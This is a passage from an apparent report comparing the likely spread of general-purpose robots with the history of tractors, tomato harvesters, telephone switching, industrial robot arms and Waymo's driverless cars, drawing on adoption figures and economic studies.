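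The three inventions dated to 1973 make a better comparison for robots. Personal computers and mobile phones took 14 years on average, while electric cars took 37. An electric car is large and expensive, and it competes with a petrol car that already does the job. A household robot would also be large and expensive, and it would compete with a person who already does the job. The starting date for electric cars is debatable, since 1973 is the year of a General Motors prototype and electric cars were on the road in the 1890s. The starting date for robots is debatable too. They have already passed the average lag if counted from the factory arms of the 1960s, but a count from the first general-purpose robot has not yet begun.

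### Generative AI is a poor guide

People who expect robots to spread quickly sometimes point to generative AI. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, almost anyone with a web browser could try it the same day, because people had spent decades buying computers and phones, and companies had spent decades building the networks between them. New users needed no new equipment, and OpenAI needed only a little more data-centre capacity for each one.

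Every robot needs its own motors, joints, sensors and battery, and someone has to assemble, deliver and repair it. Adoption also depends on how fast factories can build robots. Computers are a closer parallel to robots than software is, and they took decades to spread through homes and offices.

The parallel with ChatGPT holds for robots that people have already bought. Suppose a company has 100,000 robots at work with good arms and cameras but a mediocre policy. If its engineers trained a much better policy, they could send it to every robot overnight, and the same robots would suddenly be much more useful. A welding arm bolted to the floor would gain little from such an update. The speed of change after a breakthrough therefore depends partly on how many robots with capable hardware companies have already sold.

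### Would a human-shaped robot avoid the delays?

The best argument that robots would spread faster than electricity did is that most employers would have no old equipment to scrap. A factory owner in 1905 had already paid for a steam engine and lost that money by scrapping it. An employer pays for labour by the hour, and in many jobs people leave every year, so a care home could put robots into vacant posts and write off nothing. If David and Wright are right that electrification was slow mainly because old plant was still serviceable, robots would avoid the main cause of delay. Only firms with expensive specialized machines, such as automated warehouses, would face a loss like the factory owner's.

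Complementary equipment is a smaller obstacle too. A robot that can climb stairs, open doors and hold a mop can work in existing buildings. It still needs repair shops, spare parts and charging points. It also needs the legal items on David's list, such as rules on who pays when it drops a patient, and governments and insurers work slowly.

The two sides disagree most about the need for reorganization. Replacing a worker with a robot and changing nothing else resembles installing the Taftville motor, which drove the old shafts. Sceptics can argue that the motor brought little gain and that the large gains had to wait for new layouts. But power was a tiny part of a factory's costs, while wages are often a large part. Suppose a care home spends 40% of its budget on care staff, and robots do a quarter of their work at half the price. The home saves 5% of its total costs, about seven times the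 largest share that factories saved on coal by using group drive. Robots could therefore be worth buying even without reorganization, although motors barely were.

Sceptics reply that few jobs split so neatly. On a night shift with one carer, a robot that can do three-quarters of the tasks saves no wages, because the home still needs somebody for the rest. The home saves money only once the manager merges shifts or has one carer cover two floors. The need for similar reorganization delayed the spread of electricity, although reassigning staff is quicker than altering buildings. Only a robot that could do nearly the whole job would avoid this reorganization, and no robot is close to that in a care home.

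Price is an obstacle to adopting robots of any shape. Robot prices have fallen by about 3% a year, close to the rates for steam power and electricity and much slower than the 20% for computers. Mass production might speed up the decline, but a body with many joints is harder to make than an arm with a few. Manufacturers can reduce buyers' initial cost. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to factories and to plan and install them for free. Robot makers could rent out robots by the hour.

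The need for new skills could either speed or slow the spread of robots. Users may need little training if they can tell a robot in ordinary words what to do, and once one robot has learned a task, its maker can copy the policy to all the others of the same model. But each mechanic still has to learn to repair the machines, and managers have to find out which tasks they can safely hand over. Engineers argued over a similar question about electric motors for about thirty years.

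No general-purpose technology has ever fitted straight into existing workplaces, so nobody can say how much time this would save. Electric motors went from under 5% to 78% of factory power in thirty years, including the time spent rebuilding factories. Robots that need no rebuilding could spread faster, provided they are cheap and reliable enough. But the human shape may turn out to be a halfway stage, as group drive, with one motor running several machines, was for electricity. In a ward or kitchen designed for machines, robots might not need legs, and the building might not need wide corridors or even lights. If the history of the motor is a guide, owners will find the larger gains only when they build such places.

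## When did machines replace manual work quickly, and when slowly?

Steam engines and electric motors supplied power for many kinds of work. Other machines took over one specific physical job, such as pulling a plough, picking a crop or connecting telephone calls, and some did it far faster than others. In California, the share of tomatoes for canning and sauce that were picked by machine rose from about 1% to 95% in five years. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, took 59 years to replace its local operators with automatic switches.

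### The tractor and the horse

American farms had 26.7 million horses and mules in 1918, the most they ever had, and fewer than three million by 1960. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, measured the tractor's takeover in several ways, and its date depends heavily on the measure:

| Year | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of pulling power on farms |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 4% | 11% |
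| 1930 | 14% | 40% |
| 1940 | 23% | 65% |
| 1950 | 47% | 88% |
| 1959–60 | 72% | 97% |

Tractors supplied half of the pulling power on farms by the mid-1930s, but it took until the early 1950s for half of all farms to have one. Large farms bought them first, and one tractor did the work of several horses.

Purchases changed even earlier. By the mid-1920s horses usually made up only 15 to 30% of the new pulling power that farmers added each year. Many breeders left the business as the price of a grown horse fell relative to the cost of raising a colt. In most of the main breeding states, the number of registered stallions and jacks (male donkeys, for breeding mules) fell by more than two-thirds in about a decade. But horses already born went on working, and their average age rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12 in 1935. Farmers largely switched to buying tractors within ten years of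 the first mass-produced model, Ford's Fordson of 1917, but the horses took forty years to disappear, so counts of horses showed the change late.

Individual farms changed gradually too. In 1940, four out of five farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules, because the tractor could not yet do everything the animals did.

### A machine that did only some of the jobs

The Fordson tractor was small and cheap, and it could pull the ploughs and grain harvesters farmers already owned. But it sat too low to drive through growing corn or cotton without crushing the plants. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017) cites a 1922 calculation that such tractors could do 77% of the field work on common grains but only 38% on crops planted in rows. A corn farmer with a tractor still needed four to six horses for the remaining work, and could run the whole farm without a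 tractor using five or six. The tractor therefore replaced hardly any horses. Similarly, a robot that does three-quarters of a night carer's tasks saves a care home no wages, because the carer must still be there to do the rest.

Manufacturers knew that a more versatile tractor would sell, but they were slow to build one, and Ford never tried. International Harvester had started work on one by 1919, but its executives voted to stop the funding in 1921, and the project survived only on money set aside by the company's president. The resulting general-purpose tractor, the Farmall, went on general sale in 1925. It stood high off the ground, and it had wheels that could be adjusted to the width of a farmer's rows and a motor-driven shaft to power other implements. Between 1925 and 1930 the four leading manufacturers built about 759,000 tractors of the old type and 146,000 general-purpose ones.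 Over the next ten years they built 167,000 of the old type and 816,000 general-purpose ones.

Gross tested whether this change in design determined where tractors spread, using census figures for about a thousand Midwestern counties. Between 1925 and 1930, the share of farms with tractors rose about four percentage points more in counties with ten percentage points more of their farmland in wheat, while the amount of corn made no difference. In the 1930s the pattern reversed, and by 1940 the main corn states were within two points of the main wheat states. This sequence remained after Gross accounted for farm size, credit, government relief and the Dust Bowl. Gross estimates that if corn counties had kept pace with wheat counties, the share of Midwestern farms with a tractor would have been about a quarter higher in 1930.

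Gross separates a technology's scope (the set of jobs it can do) from its scale (the share of potential users who have bought it). Manufacturers tend to start with a narrow scope because some jobs already have suitable equipment, as wheat farming did, and because a versatile machine costs more to develop. Part of the benefit of versatility also goes to the companies that make the attachments, so the inventor has too little reason to pay for it.

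The tractor is the closest historical parallel to a robot whose range of tasks widens. A tractor that could do 38% of a corn farmer's field work was a poor purchase, but one that could do nearly all of it could replace a whole team of horses. The range of tasks a machine can do, like its reliability, can therefore have a threshold above which the machine becomes worth buying.

### Were farmers too slow?

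Manuelli and Seshadri argue in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* that American farmers bought tractors about as fast as was economical, though many historians have thought they should have bought them sooner. In their model, a farmer picks the cheapest mix of tractors, horses and hired labour each year and has no trouble borrowing, learning or renting. Using actual prices and wages for 1910 to 1960, the model predicts tractor purchases at about the pace that American farmers made them.

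Tractor quality and farm wages set that pace. The model's index of tractor quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. Wages mattered because working with horses takes more labour. Farm wages halved between 1930 and 1934, which made horses cheaper to use, and doubled during the 1940s. When Manuelli and Seshadri held wages at their 1910 level, the model had about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s, and when they held quality at its 1910 level, it had far too few in every decade.

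Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of their model's settings to match the actual numbers of horses and tractors in 1910 and 1960, so only the path between those dates tests the model. Gross adds that a national average of tractor quality hides the main problem, since the Fordson worked well for wheat but was useless for tending corn at any price. In both accounts, farmers mostly had good reasons to wait. Gross argues that they were waiting for a machine that could do their particular work, while Manuelli and Seshadri argue that they were waiting for better machines and higher wages.

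Cheap horses may also have slowed the switch to tractors. Olmstead and Rhode point out that farmers who bought tractors sold horses and needed less feed, which made horses cheaper for everyone else. In Alabama, Mississippi, Tennessee and Kentucky, horse prices fell by half between 1920 and 1925, although barely 1% of farms there had a tractor. Caterpillar dealers in California shipped trade-in horses to the South to avoid flooding the local market. Manuelli and Seshadri find that horse prices made hardly any difference, because the price of the animal was a small part of the cost of using it. But their model covers the whole country, so it cannot rule out a delay in one region.

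By 1960 the tractor was saving the labour of about 1.7 million people, or 24% of farm employment that year by Olmstead and Rhode's estimate. The tractor accounted for about 27% of the fall in farm employment since 1910.

### Cotton

In 1940, 45% of farms in the northern plains had a tractor, but only 4% did in Alabama, Mississippi, Tennessee and Kentucky. The economic historian Warren Whatley, cited by Gross, attributes much of the gap to the cotton harvest. No machine could pick cotton, so landowners needed many workers for a short season. They secured them by taking on families for the whole year as tenants or sharecroppers, who farmed a plot in return for part of the crop. A landowner who already had these families on the land gained little from a tractor that ploughed in the spring, so people and mules kept doing the ploughing.

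Texas and Oklahoma grew cotton too, but migrant workers picked it. Farmers there could mechanize the work before the harvest without losing their pickers, and they began doing so in the late 1920s, long before a usable picking machine existed. Since the same tractors were on sale in both regions, the technology alone cannot explain the difference.

The cotton plant also made a picker very hard to design. Whatley suspects that inventors had little reason to persist while plantations had cheap labour under contract. Manufacturers began selling pickers in quantity only after the Second World War, and the machines needed about twenty-five years to replace hand picking on nearly the whole American crop. Tractors spread through the South in the same period. In Alabama, Mississippi, Tennessee and Kentucky, the share of farms with one rose from 8% in 1945 to 47% in 1959. The picker was not the only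 cause of this spread, since farm wages had also risen steeply. But the case suggests that a single task no machine can do may keep people working by hand at many others, and that a machine for that task can then displace them all within a few years.

### The tomato harvester

The switch to machine-picked tomatoes was the fastest of the four. The figures below come from The Henry Ford, a museum of American history in Michigan, and from de la Peña (2013):

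| Year | Harvesters in use in California | Share of processing tomatoes picked by machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 25 | 0.5% |
| 1963 | About 60 | About 1% |
| 1965 | 250 | 20% |
| 1966 | 512 | 70% |
| 1968 | Over 1,450 | 95% |
| 1970 | – | 99.9% |

The figure for 1966 looks too high. If each machine had picked the same share of the crop as in 1965, 512 machines would have picked about 40%. Vegetable Growers News' *Decades of development lead to mechanization of agriculture* (2016) gives slightly different figures, 25% for 1965 and 95% for 1970. But in every source, machines picked almost none of the crop in the early 1960s and almost all of it by the end of the decade.

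The switch to machine-picked tomatoes took years of preparation. Around 1949 the plant breeder Jack Hanna and the engineer Coby Lorenzen, both at the University of California's Davis campus, began to develop a tomato and a machine together. People picked a field several times as the fruit ripened, but the harvester went over it only once, so Hanna needed tomatoes that ripened together, came off the vine easily and survived rough handling. Miyao and Hartsough (2010), two University of California specialists, date his selection of such plants to well before the machine. By 1961 a California company, Blackwelder, was selling a harvester, with VF-145 as the recommended variety. Canneries, which according to UC Davis had previously paid extra for hand-picked tomatoes, then had to refit their factories to take machine-picked fruit.

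The machine was already on sale, but few growers bought it until their labour supply changed. Under the Bracero programme, Mexican workers came to the United States on temporary permits, and by the early 1960s more of them worked on processing tomatoes than on any other crop. The last Braceros arrived in 1964. According to the Center for Immigration Studies (2024), a think tank that favours lower immigration, Congress had debated ending the programme for several years, but farmers were still surprised when it ended. Machines went from picking a few per cent of the crop to picking most of it in about two harvests. They also halved the cost of harvesting, according to Invention & Technology, so growers had no reason to return to hand picking.

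Tomato growing also moved from small fields around Sacramento to flatter, reliably irrigated land near Fresno, according to De la Peña. Harvesters eventually cost $200,000, which pushed out farmers who grew tomatoes as a sideline.

The five-year switch therefore followed more than a decade of research. A general-purpose robot is supposed to handle the tomato as it is, without a breeder first having to develop a tougher one. But a sudden shortage of workers, like the one after the Bracero programme ended, might still make a robot worth buying even if the robot had not improved.

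### Telephone switching

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889. AT&T did not install its first dial telephones until 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) reports that 32% of AT&T's network was automatic by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island off California, closed in 1978.

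For part of the first thirty years, automatic telephone switches were not good enough to replace operators. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it was neither cheaper nor better than its operators. The equipment did not match them on speed and errors until the late 1910s.

The rest of the delay came from how much else depended on the operators. They took callers' requests, connected and timed the calls, wrote the billing tickets, looked up numbers and helped callers in trouble. AT&T had to find another way to do each of these things, and to supply new telephones, directories and sometimes buildings. It used newspapers, radio, cinema and live demonstrations to teach people to dial. Callers in big cities had always asked for an exchange by name. AT&T therefore printed letters beside the numbers on the dial, so that callers could dial the first three letters of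 the name.

After 1919, larger cities switched to automatic telephone exchanges before smaller towns. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so a town with 1,000 telephones has about half a million and a city with 45,000 has more than a billion. Operators in a large city had to pass calls between more exchanges and learn more switchboard positions, so the cost of each call rose as the network grew. Automatic switches therefore saved a lot of money in large cities but very little in small towns. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least partly converted, compared with only 7% of those outside the largest 500.

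AT&T was a regulated monopoly, which may have slowed its automation. Feigenbaum and Gross answer that automation took from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia, under different rules. But state-owned organizations ran the telephones in both countries, so the comparison does not show how fast competing companies would have automated.

Most cities of up to 100,000 people switched every telephone subscriber to dial service in a single event, so the change was sudden for local operators. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses newspaper reports to date these events and census records to follow the women affected. The number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80%. Ten years later, women who had been operators in those cities were less likely to be employed than similar women elsewhere, and those who did work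 were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations.

Younger women who started looking for work afterwards were as likely to have jobs as young women had been before. More of them became typists and secretaries, often in industries that had not previously employed such workers, and others took lower-paid work such as serving food. Most of the harm therefore fell on the operators who lost their jobs.

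### Sudden in one place, slow across the country

The cases look very different at different scales:

| Machine | Pace in one place or crop | Pace across a wider area |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic switch | A single event in most towns | 59 years for the whole AT&T network |
| Tomato harvester | From 1% to 95% of California's processing tomatoes in five years | 20% less harvest labour per acre across all horticultural crops by 1976 |
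| Tractor | From 29% to 55% of Iowa farms in the 1930s | From 4% to 81% of American farms between 1920 and 1969 |

The figure for all horticultural crops comes from an earlier Center for Immigration Studies paper, which calls 1960 to 1975 a period of relatively massive mechanization. Most tomato-picking work disappeared, while the average amount of work across fruit and vegetables fell by about 1 or 2% a year.

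Tractors took over fairly slowly, even within a single state, because each farmer chose when to buy one and most kept some horses afterwards. The switch was abrupt where the machine could do nearly the whole job and one event affected everyone at once, such as a telephone company's decision to convert a town's exchange or the loss of the Bracero workers who picked tomatoes.

These cases are not a random sample. All are American, three come from farming, and all ended with machines doing nearly all the work. Historians study them partly because they were unusually fast or famously slow. Jobs that inventors tried and failed to mechanize are missing. Manuelli and Seshadri cite two broader collections of innovations. The 21 in one took an average of 15 years to go from 10% to 90% of their eventual use, and most of the 265 in the other took between 15 and 30 years. Those collections also contain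 only innovations that spread.

### Would one robot make the switches coincide?

National totals moved slowly partly because the local switches happened at different times. Suppose that fifty occupations of equal size each go from no robots to all robots over five years. If one occupation starts each year, the whole change takes 54 years, and the share of work done by robots never rises by more than two percentage points a year. If ten start each year, the whole change takes nine years and the share rises by up to 20 points a year, even though each occupation still takes five years to switch.

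Mechanization started at different times in different jobs partly because engineers had to invent a separate machine for each one. The end of the Bracero programme was close to a test of this, because it affected many crops in the same year. Tomato growers had a harvester and a tomato suited to it, so they switched to machine picking. Growers of some other crops still picked by hand, but replaced boxes of 50 or 60 pounds with 1,000-pound bins that forklifts could carry. If a capable general-purpose robot had been on sale in 1965, all of them could have adopted it at once.

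From 1925 the Farmall tractor suited corn, cotton and vegetables, so it is a partial test of how a machine's versatility affects the timing of adoption. Corn states caught up with wheat states in tractor use by 1940. Michigan and Wisconsin, which mostly grew hay, caught up in the 1940s, when the war drew workers off the land, and the cotton South did so mainly after 1945. These regions could start at the same time because the tractor was versatile, but differences in wages, labour contracts and horse prices still spread the change over about thirty years.

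The Farmall was also less versatile than it sounds, because each job needed its own attachment. In 1940, 55% of Iowa farms had a tractor but only about 10% had a mechanical corn harvester. A robot that could use ordinary tools would avoid some of this delay, but customers would still differ in how reliable they needed it to be. Robots might also slow their own spread by lowering the wages of the people they compete with, as tractors lowered the price of horses.

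Robots, unlike tractors, could gain new abilities overnight from a software update. If one new control policy took robots past the threshold in many occupations at once, and enough robots were available, the starting dates could fall much closer together than they did for farm machines.

Switches to machines would also be harder on workers if they happened at the same time. Telephone operating made up only about 2% of young women's employment, and most cities had other work for those who would have become operators. Feigenbaum and Gross found that lost jobs tended to outnumber new ones in cities where other work was scarce, such as those dominated by manufacturing or hit hard by the Great Depression.

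## What do industrial robots and driverless cars show?

Industrial robot arms and driverless cars come closer to general-purpose robots than earlier machines such as tractors and telephone switches, which engineers built for particular jobs. The owner of a robot arm can in principle program it to do almost anything within its reach, and driverless cars use learned policies to drive on streets that nobody has adapted for them. Robot arms have spread for six decades without taking over much physical work. Driverless cars missed almost every forecast of the 2010s, but one company's weekly rides then grew 25-fold in two years.

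### Sixty years of robot arms

George Devol applied for a patent on a robot arm in 1954. In 1961 General Motors put the arm, called Unimate, to work at a plant near Trenton, New Jersey, lifting hot metal parts out of a die-casting machine. It moved through a list of positions stored on a magnetic drum. By the end of the 1960s General Motors was also using such arms to weld car bodies.

The International Federation of Robotics, or IFR, publishes a timeline of robot history as well as its annual count. Together they show how the number of robots in use has grown:

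| Year | Industrial robots in use worldwide | Average growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 3,000 | – |
| 1983 | 66,000 | 36% |
| 2003 | 800,000 | 13% |
| 2025 | 5 million | 9% |

The growth rate has fallen in each period. Yearly sales also stay flat for long stretches. Factories installed 542,000 robots in 2024, the fourth year in a row above 500,000 (Francis, 2025, *Global robot demand in factories ‘doubles over 10 years’*). In 2025 they installed just over 600,000. The IFR expects 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, or growth of about 7% a year after 2026.

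China, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany together installed about four-fifths of the world's new industrial robots in 2025, and China alone installed 354,000. China's installations rose by 59,000 that year, about as much as the world total, so the rest of the world installed about as many as the year before. Japan installed 19% fewer and Germany 8% fewer. After six decades of industrial robots, there are only 132 for every 10,000 manufacturing employees worldwide and 231 in the European Union, according to Hernández Dalas (2026), in *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas*.

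Outside factories, companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025. According to the IFR, 117,000 of these were for transport and logistics, where robots mostly carry things from one place to another.

### Why strong, precise arms automated so few tasks

The arm is often the smaller part of the cost of installing an industrial robot. Someone also has to design a gripper for the part, build trays that hold each part in exactly the right position, put up a safety fence, and write and test the program. Most of this work can't be reused for the next product.

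In an invented example, a robot arm costs $40,000 and lasts ten years, or $4,000 a year. Setting it up costs another $80,000, all of which the factory loses when the product changes. The worker it would replace costs $50,000 a year. If the product stays the same for five years, the robot costs $20,000 a year. If the product changes every year, the robot costs $84,000 a year. The robot and the worker cost the same when a product lasts about 21 months.

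Halving the price of the arm would shorten the payback period by less than a month, while halving the cost of the set-up would shorten it to about 10 months. This is partly why decades of falling robot prices opened up so few new jobs for robots. A policy that generalizes matters so much commercially because it could eliminate most of the set-up. The IFR reports that easier programming and integration are already lowering the cost of deploying robots.

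Car makers were the natural first customers for industrial robots because they build the same body shell hundreds of thousands of times over several years. But people still do most of the final assembly, where they fit seats and trim and thread floppy bundles of wire through the body. Tesla tried to automate much more of Model 3 production. In April 2018, with output far behind schedule, its chief executive, Elon Musk, called the "excessive automation" a mistake.

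### What the arms did to productivity and jobs

Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at Work*, compared industries that added many robots per hour of work with industries that added few, in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. They estimate that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to the growth of output per hour, close to what Crafts found for steam engines and railways at their height in Britain. They found no significant fall in total hours worked, although low-skilled workers' share of those hours fell.

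Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared US commuting areas by their exposure to robots, which they calculated from each area's industries in 1990 and the later spread of robots in those industries. They estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. The country added roughly one robot per thousand workers during the study period, which implies a loss of several hundred thousand jobs.

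The two pairs of economists disagree partly because they counted different things. An industry that buys robots can cut its prices, sell more and keep its staff, while a competitor without robots shrinks. A comparison of places, unlike a comparison of industries, also includes the shops and restaurants that lose customers when a car plant cuts jobs. Graetz and Michaels studied mostly European countries, where labour laws and unions may have protected jobs. Neither pair could observe national employment both with and without robots, so both had to infer the total effect from differences between industries or areas.

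Both studies also end their main analysis in 2007, when the world had about a million industrial robots. The robots they cover were fixed machines that did a narrow set of tasks, and displaced workers could move to the many jobs those machines could not do.

### From the desert to the first paid rides

Driving is a physical task that engineers cannot simplify with trays and fences, as they do factory work. In March 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, offered a million dollars to any team whose vehicle could drive itself across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle traveled a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's won. In 2007 DARPA moved the contest to the streets of a closed air base, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules among human drivers and one another. Six vehicles finished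 the 60-mile course, and Carnegie Mellon University's won.

Google started its own project, now the company Waymo, in 2009 with people from those teams. After such rapid progress, several executives expected driverless cars to arrive soon. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said in September 2012 that ordinary people would experience them within five years. In August 2016 Mark Fields, Ford's chief executive, promised a car with no steering wheel for ride-hailing services by 2021. Two months later Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017.

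None of these forecasts came true on time. Waymo began charging passengers near Phoenix, Arizona, in December 2018, but with an employee at the wheel. It opened a service without drivers to the public there in 2020, eight years after Brin's forecast and thirteen years after cars had driven themselves round the air base. Ford had no driverless service in 2021 and closed its driverless-car venture the next year.

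### The long tail of rare situations

The cars of 2007 could handle nearly everything that usually happens on a road, but safe driving requires much greater reliability. In the places where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's average ride in California is 4.25 miles, so a human driver would have one injury crash in about 62,000 rides of that length. To match that, Waymo must complete 99.998% of rides without an injury crash. It now provides about 500,000 rides a week. At the human rate, it would have about eight injury crashes a week, compared with 5,000 if it completed only 99% of rides without one.

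Common situations, such as a red light or a cyclist, make up most of driving. The rest is a huge number of very rare situations, known as the long tail. Chris Urmson, who led Google's driverless car project, used to show a video in which one of its cars met a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck round the road with a broom.

A simple model shows why the last fraction of a per cent takes so long. Suppose the kth most common kind of situation occurs with frequency 0.61/k², so that the frequencies add up to one. The kinds beyond rank N then make up about 0.61/N of all situations. To cover 99% of situations, a car must handle the 61 most common kinds. To cover 99.999%, it must handle about 61,000 kinds, a thousand times as many. The rarest of the 61 turns up once in about 6,000 situations and the rarest of the 61,000 once in about six billion, so a car needs about a million times as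 much driving to meet the second as the first.

Real roads may not follow this formula, and the model assumes that a car learns each kind of situation separately. A policy that generalizes would handle an unfamiliar situation because it resembled familiar ones, so it would not have to encounter every kind. How long a car takes to master rare situations therefore depends heavily on how well its policy generalizes.

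Rare situations can also do great damage to a company. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car struck her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath it. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a stop sign, but many sent remote staff requests for confirmation at the same time, and the resulting backlog left cars stopped in the street.

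Proving that a car is safe takes almost as long. If a car causes r deaths per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without causing one is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when n = 3/r. American roads have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Any death would raise the distance required. Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, seventeen years after the project began.

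### How safe the cars are now

Injury crashes are much more common than deaths, so the evidence on them is stronger. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same 271 million miles would have had about 1,020 injury crashes, while its cars had about 180, or 82% fewer. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the figures are about 58 and 3. The reduction in injury crashes was largest for crashes involving no other vehicle (97%) and crashes at junctions (96%), and smallest for front-to-rear crashes (48%).

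Waymo chose the method for its own comparison, but an outside study also found that its cars crash less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, removed duplicate and trivial reports from federal data and kept only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish how far their cars drive.

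Waymo's record is also limited because its cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Hubbard (2026) analyses the California regulator's data for the third quarter of 2026 and reports that remote staff helped the cars 161,824 times. That is about four times per 100 rides, or once every 206 miles, and the rate per mile did not improve on the previous quarter.

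### Waymo and its rivals

Waymo's fleet had reached about 4,000 cars by November 2026. More than two-thirds were in San Francisco (over 1,200), Los Angeles (over 900) and Phoenix (over 500), judging by a September Bloomberg table reproduced in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). Denver, San Diego and Tampa had a few dozen each. Herger's estimate of four million rides a month is probably too high, because it includes 1.4 million for the San Francisco area, nearly as many as the regulator counted for all of California in a record month.

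Waymo's closest rival in size is Apollo Go, owned by the Chinese company Baidu. It provided 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025 and about 250,000 a week that October, when Waymo was probably providing somewhat more. Two other Chinese companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, each had roughly a thousand robotaxis at the beginning of 2026.

In the United States, Amazon's Zoox carries passengers in Las Vegas in a vehicle without a steering wheel. Tesla began offering rides in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and has since expanded. Its Houston service area covers about 250 square miles, roughly what Waymo added across five existing markets in one week of October 2026 (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Service areas are a poor guide to the number of rides, since a company can cover a large city with few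 cars.

### Gradual or abrupt?

Waymo's capability improved gradually for more than a decade, though the public could see little of it. Waymo then removed the driver, which turned that improvement into a service. Its expansion to new cities has sped up recently. Waymo opened in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. By October 2026 it was operating in 15 cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*).

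The preparation for each city has shortened too. Near Phoenix, Waymo took almost three years to go from its first cars with no one at the wheel to a service open to the public. In July 2026 it announced that it would soon remove the staff from its cars in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, and by September 1 it was carrying paying passengers there. Waymo's system is generalizing to new cities, though the company maps each one beforehand. The $16 billion Waymo raised in February also helped.

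The adoption curve was steep and then bent:

| Date | Waymo's paid rides per week |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| December 2025 | 450,000 |
| November 2026 | Over 500,000 |

The first two figures come from eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* and the last two from Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Rides doubled about every five months up to April 2025, then rose by 80% over the next eight months. eWeek had extrapolated the early growth to a million rides a week by early 2026, but the official figure went eight months without changing, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. FutureSearch expects Waymo to announce about 650,000 rides a week in early 2027.

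The slowdown does not seem to come from a shortage of cars. In California, Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second but provided 3% fewer rides, and 48% of their miles were driven without a passenger. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars were driving in new areas to prepare for service there, and that service had not fully recovered from a pause of more than two months in freeway driving. September was still a record month, 50% above the year before. So even a service that works can grow very quickly from a small base and then slow to a pace more like ordinary business expansion.

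The effect of driverless cars on work is barely visible nationally. Uber handled about 11 billion trips and deliveries worldwide in 2024, more than 400 times Waymo's current yearly rate. The effect may be visible locally. Tidmarsh (2026), in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, reports that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate Waymo's effect from that of other changes in the city, such as more drivers or fewer visitors.

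No one has shown that Waymo's driverless service is profitable. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports Waymo's results as part of a division that lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. The division includes other businesses, so the loss is not all Waymo's.

### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

Some differences suggest that household and workshop robots could arrive faster than driverless cars did. Dropping a towel wastes a few seconds, while a crash can kill, so a laundry-folding robot might be worth having even if it succeeds only 95% of the time. It can also try again or wait ten minutes for remote help, which a car in traffic cannot do. Warehouse robots need no permit from a state regulator, and a company can deploy them while they are still mediocre and collect data from their mistakes, whereas Waymo had to be better than most human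 drivers before it could remove the driver.

This advantage shrinks for the jobs that matter most. A robot that lifts a frail person out of bed or carries boiling water past a child needs reliability much closer to a driverless car's, and it also has to handle many kinds of rare situations.

Other differences suggest that robots could take longer. A car does one task, on roads whose lanes, signs and rules are much the same everywhere. Its policy controls little more than steering, acceleration and braking, whereas a household robot has dozens of joints. A driver mainly tries to avoid touching anything, but a household robot has to handle things that bend, slip, spill and break. Homes and workshops also involve thousands of kinds of task. If each had its own long tail of rare cases, engineers would face Waymo's problem many times over, unless learning one task made the next one easier.

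Collecting data and preparing the environment are also harder for home robots than for driverless cars. Anyone can fit cameras to a car and record a person driving it to work, but hardly anybody already operates a robot arm at home. Waymo can map San Francisco once and spread the cost over more than a thousand cars and millions of rides. A company that had to map and test each kitchen could spread the cost over only one family, which would put it in the same position as the factory whose product changes every year.

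## Can robots now work in places and on tasks they were not trained for?

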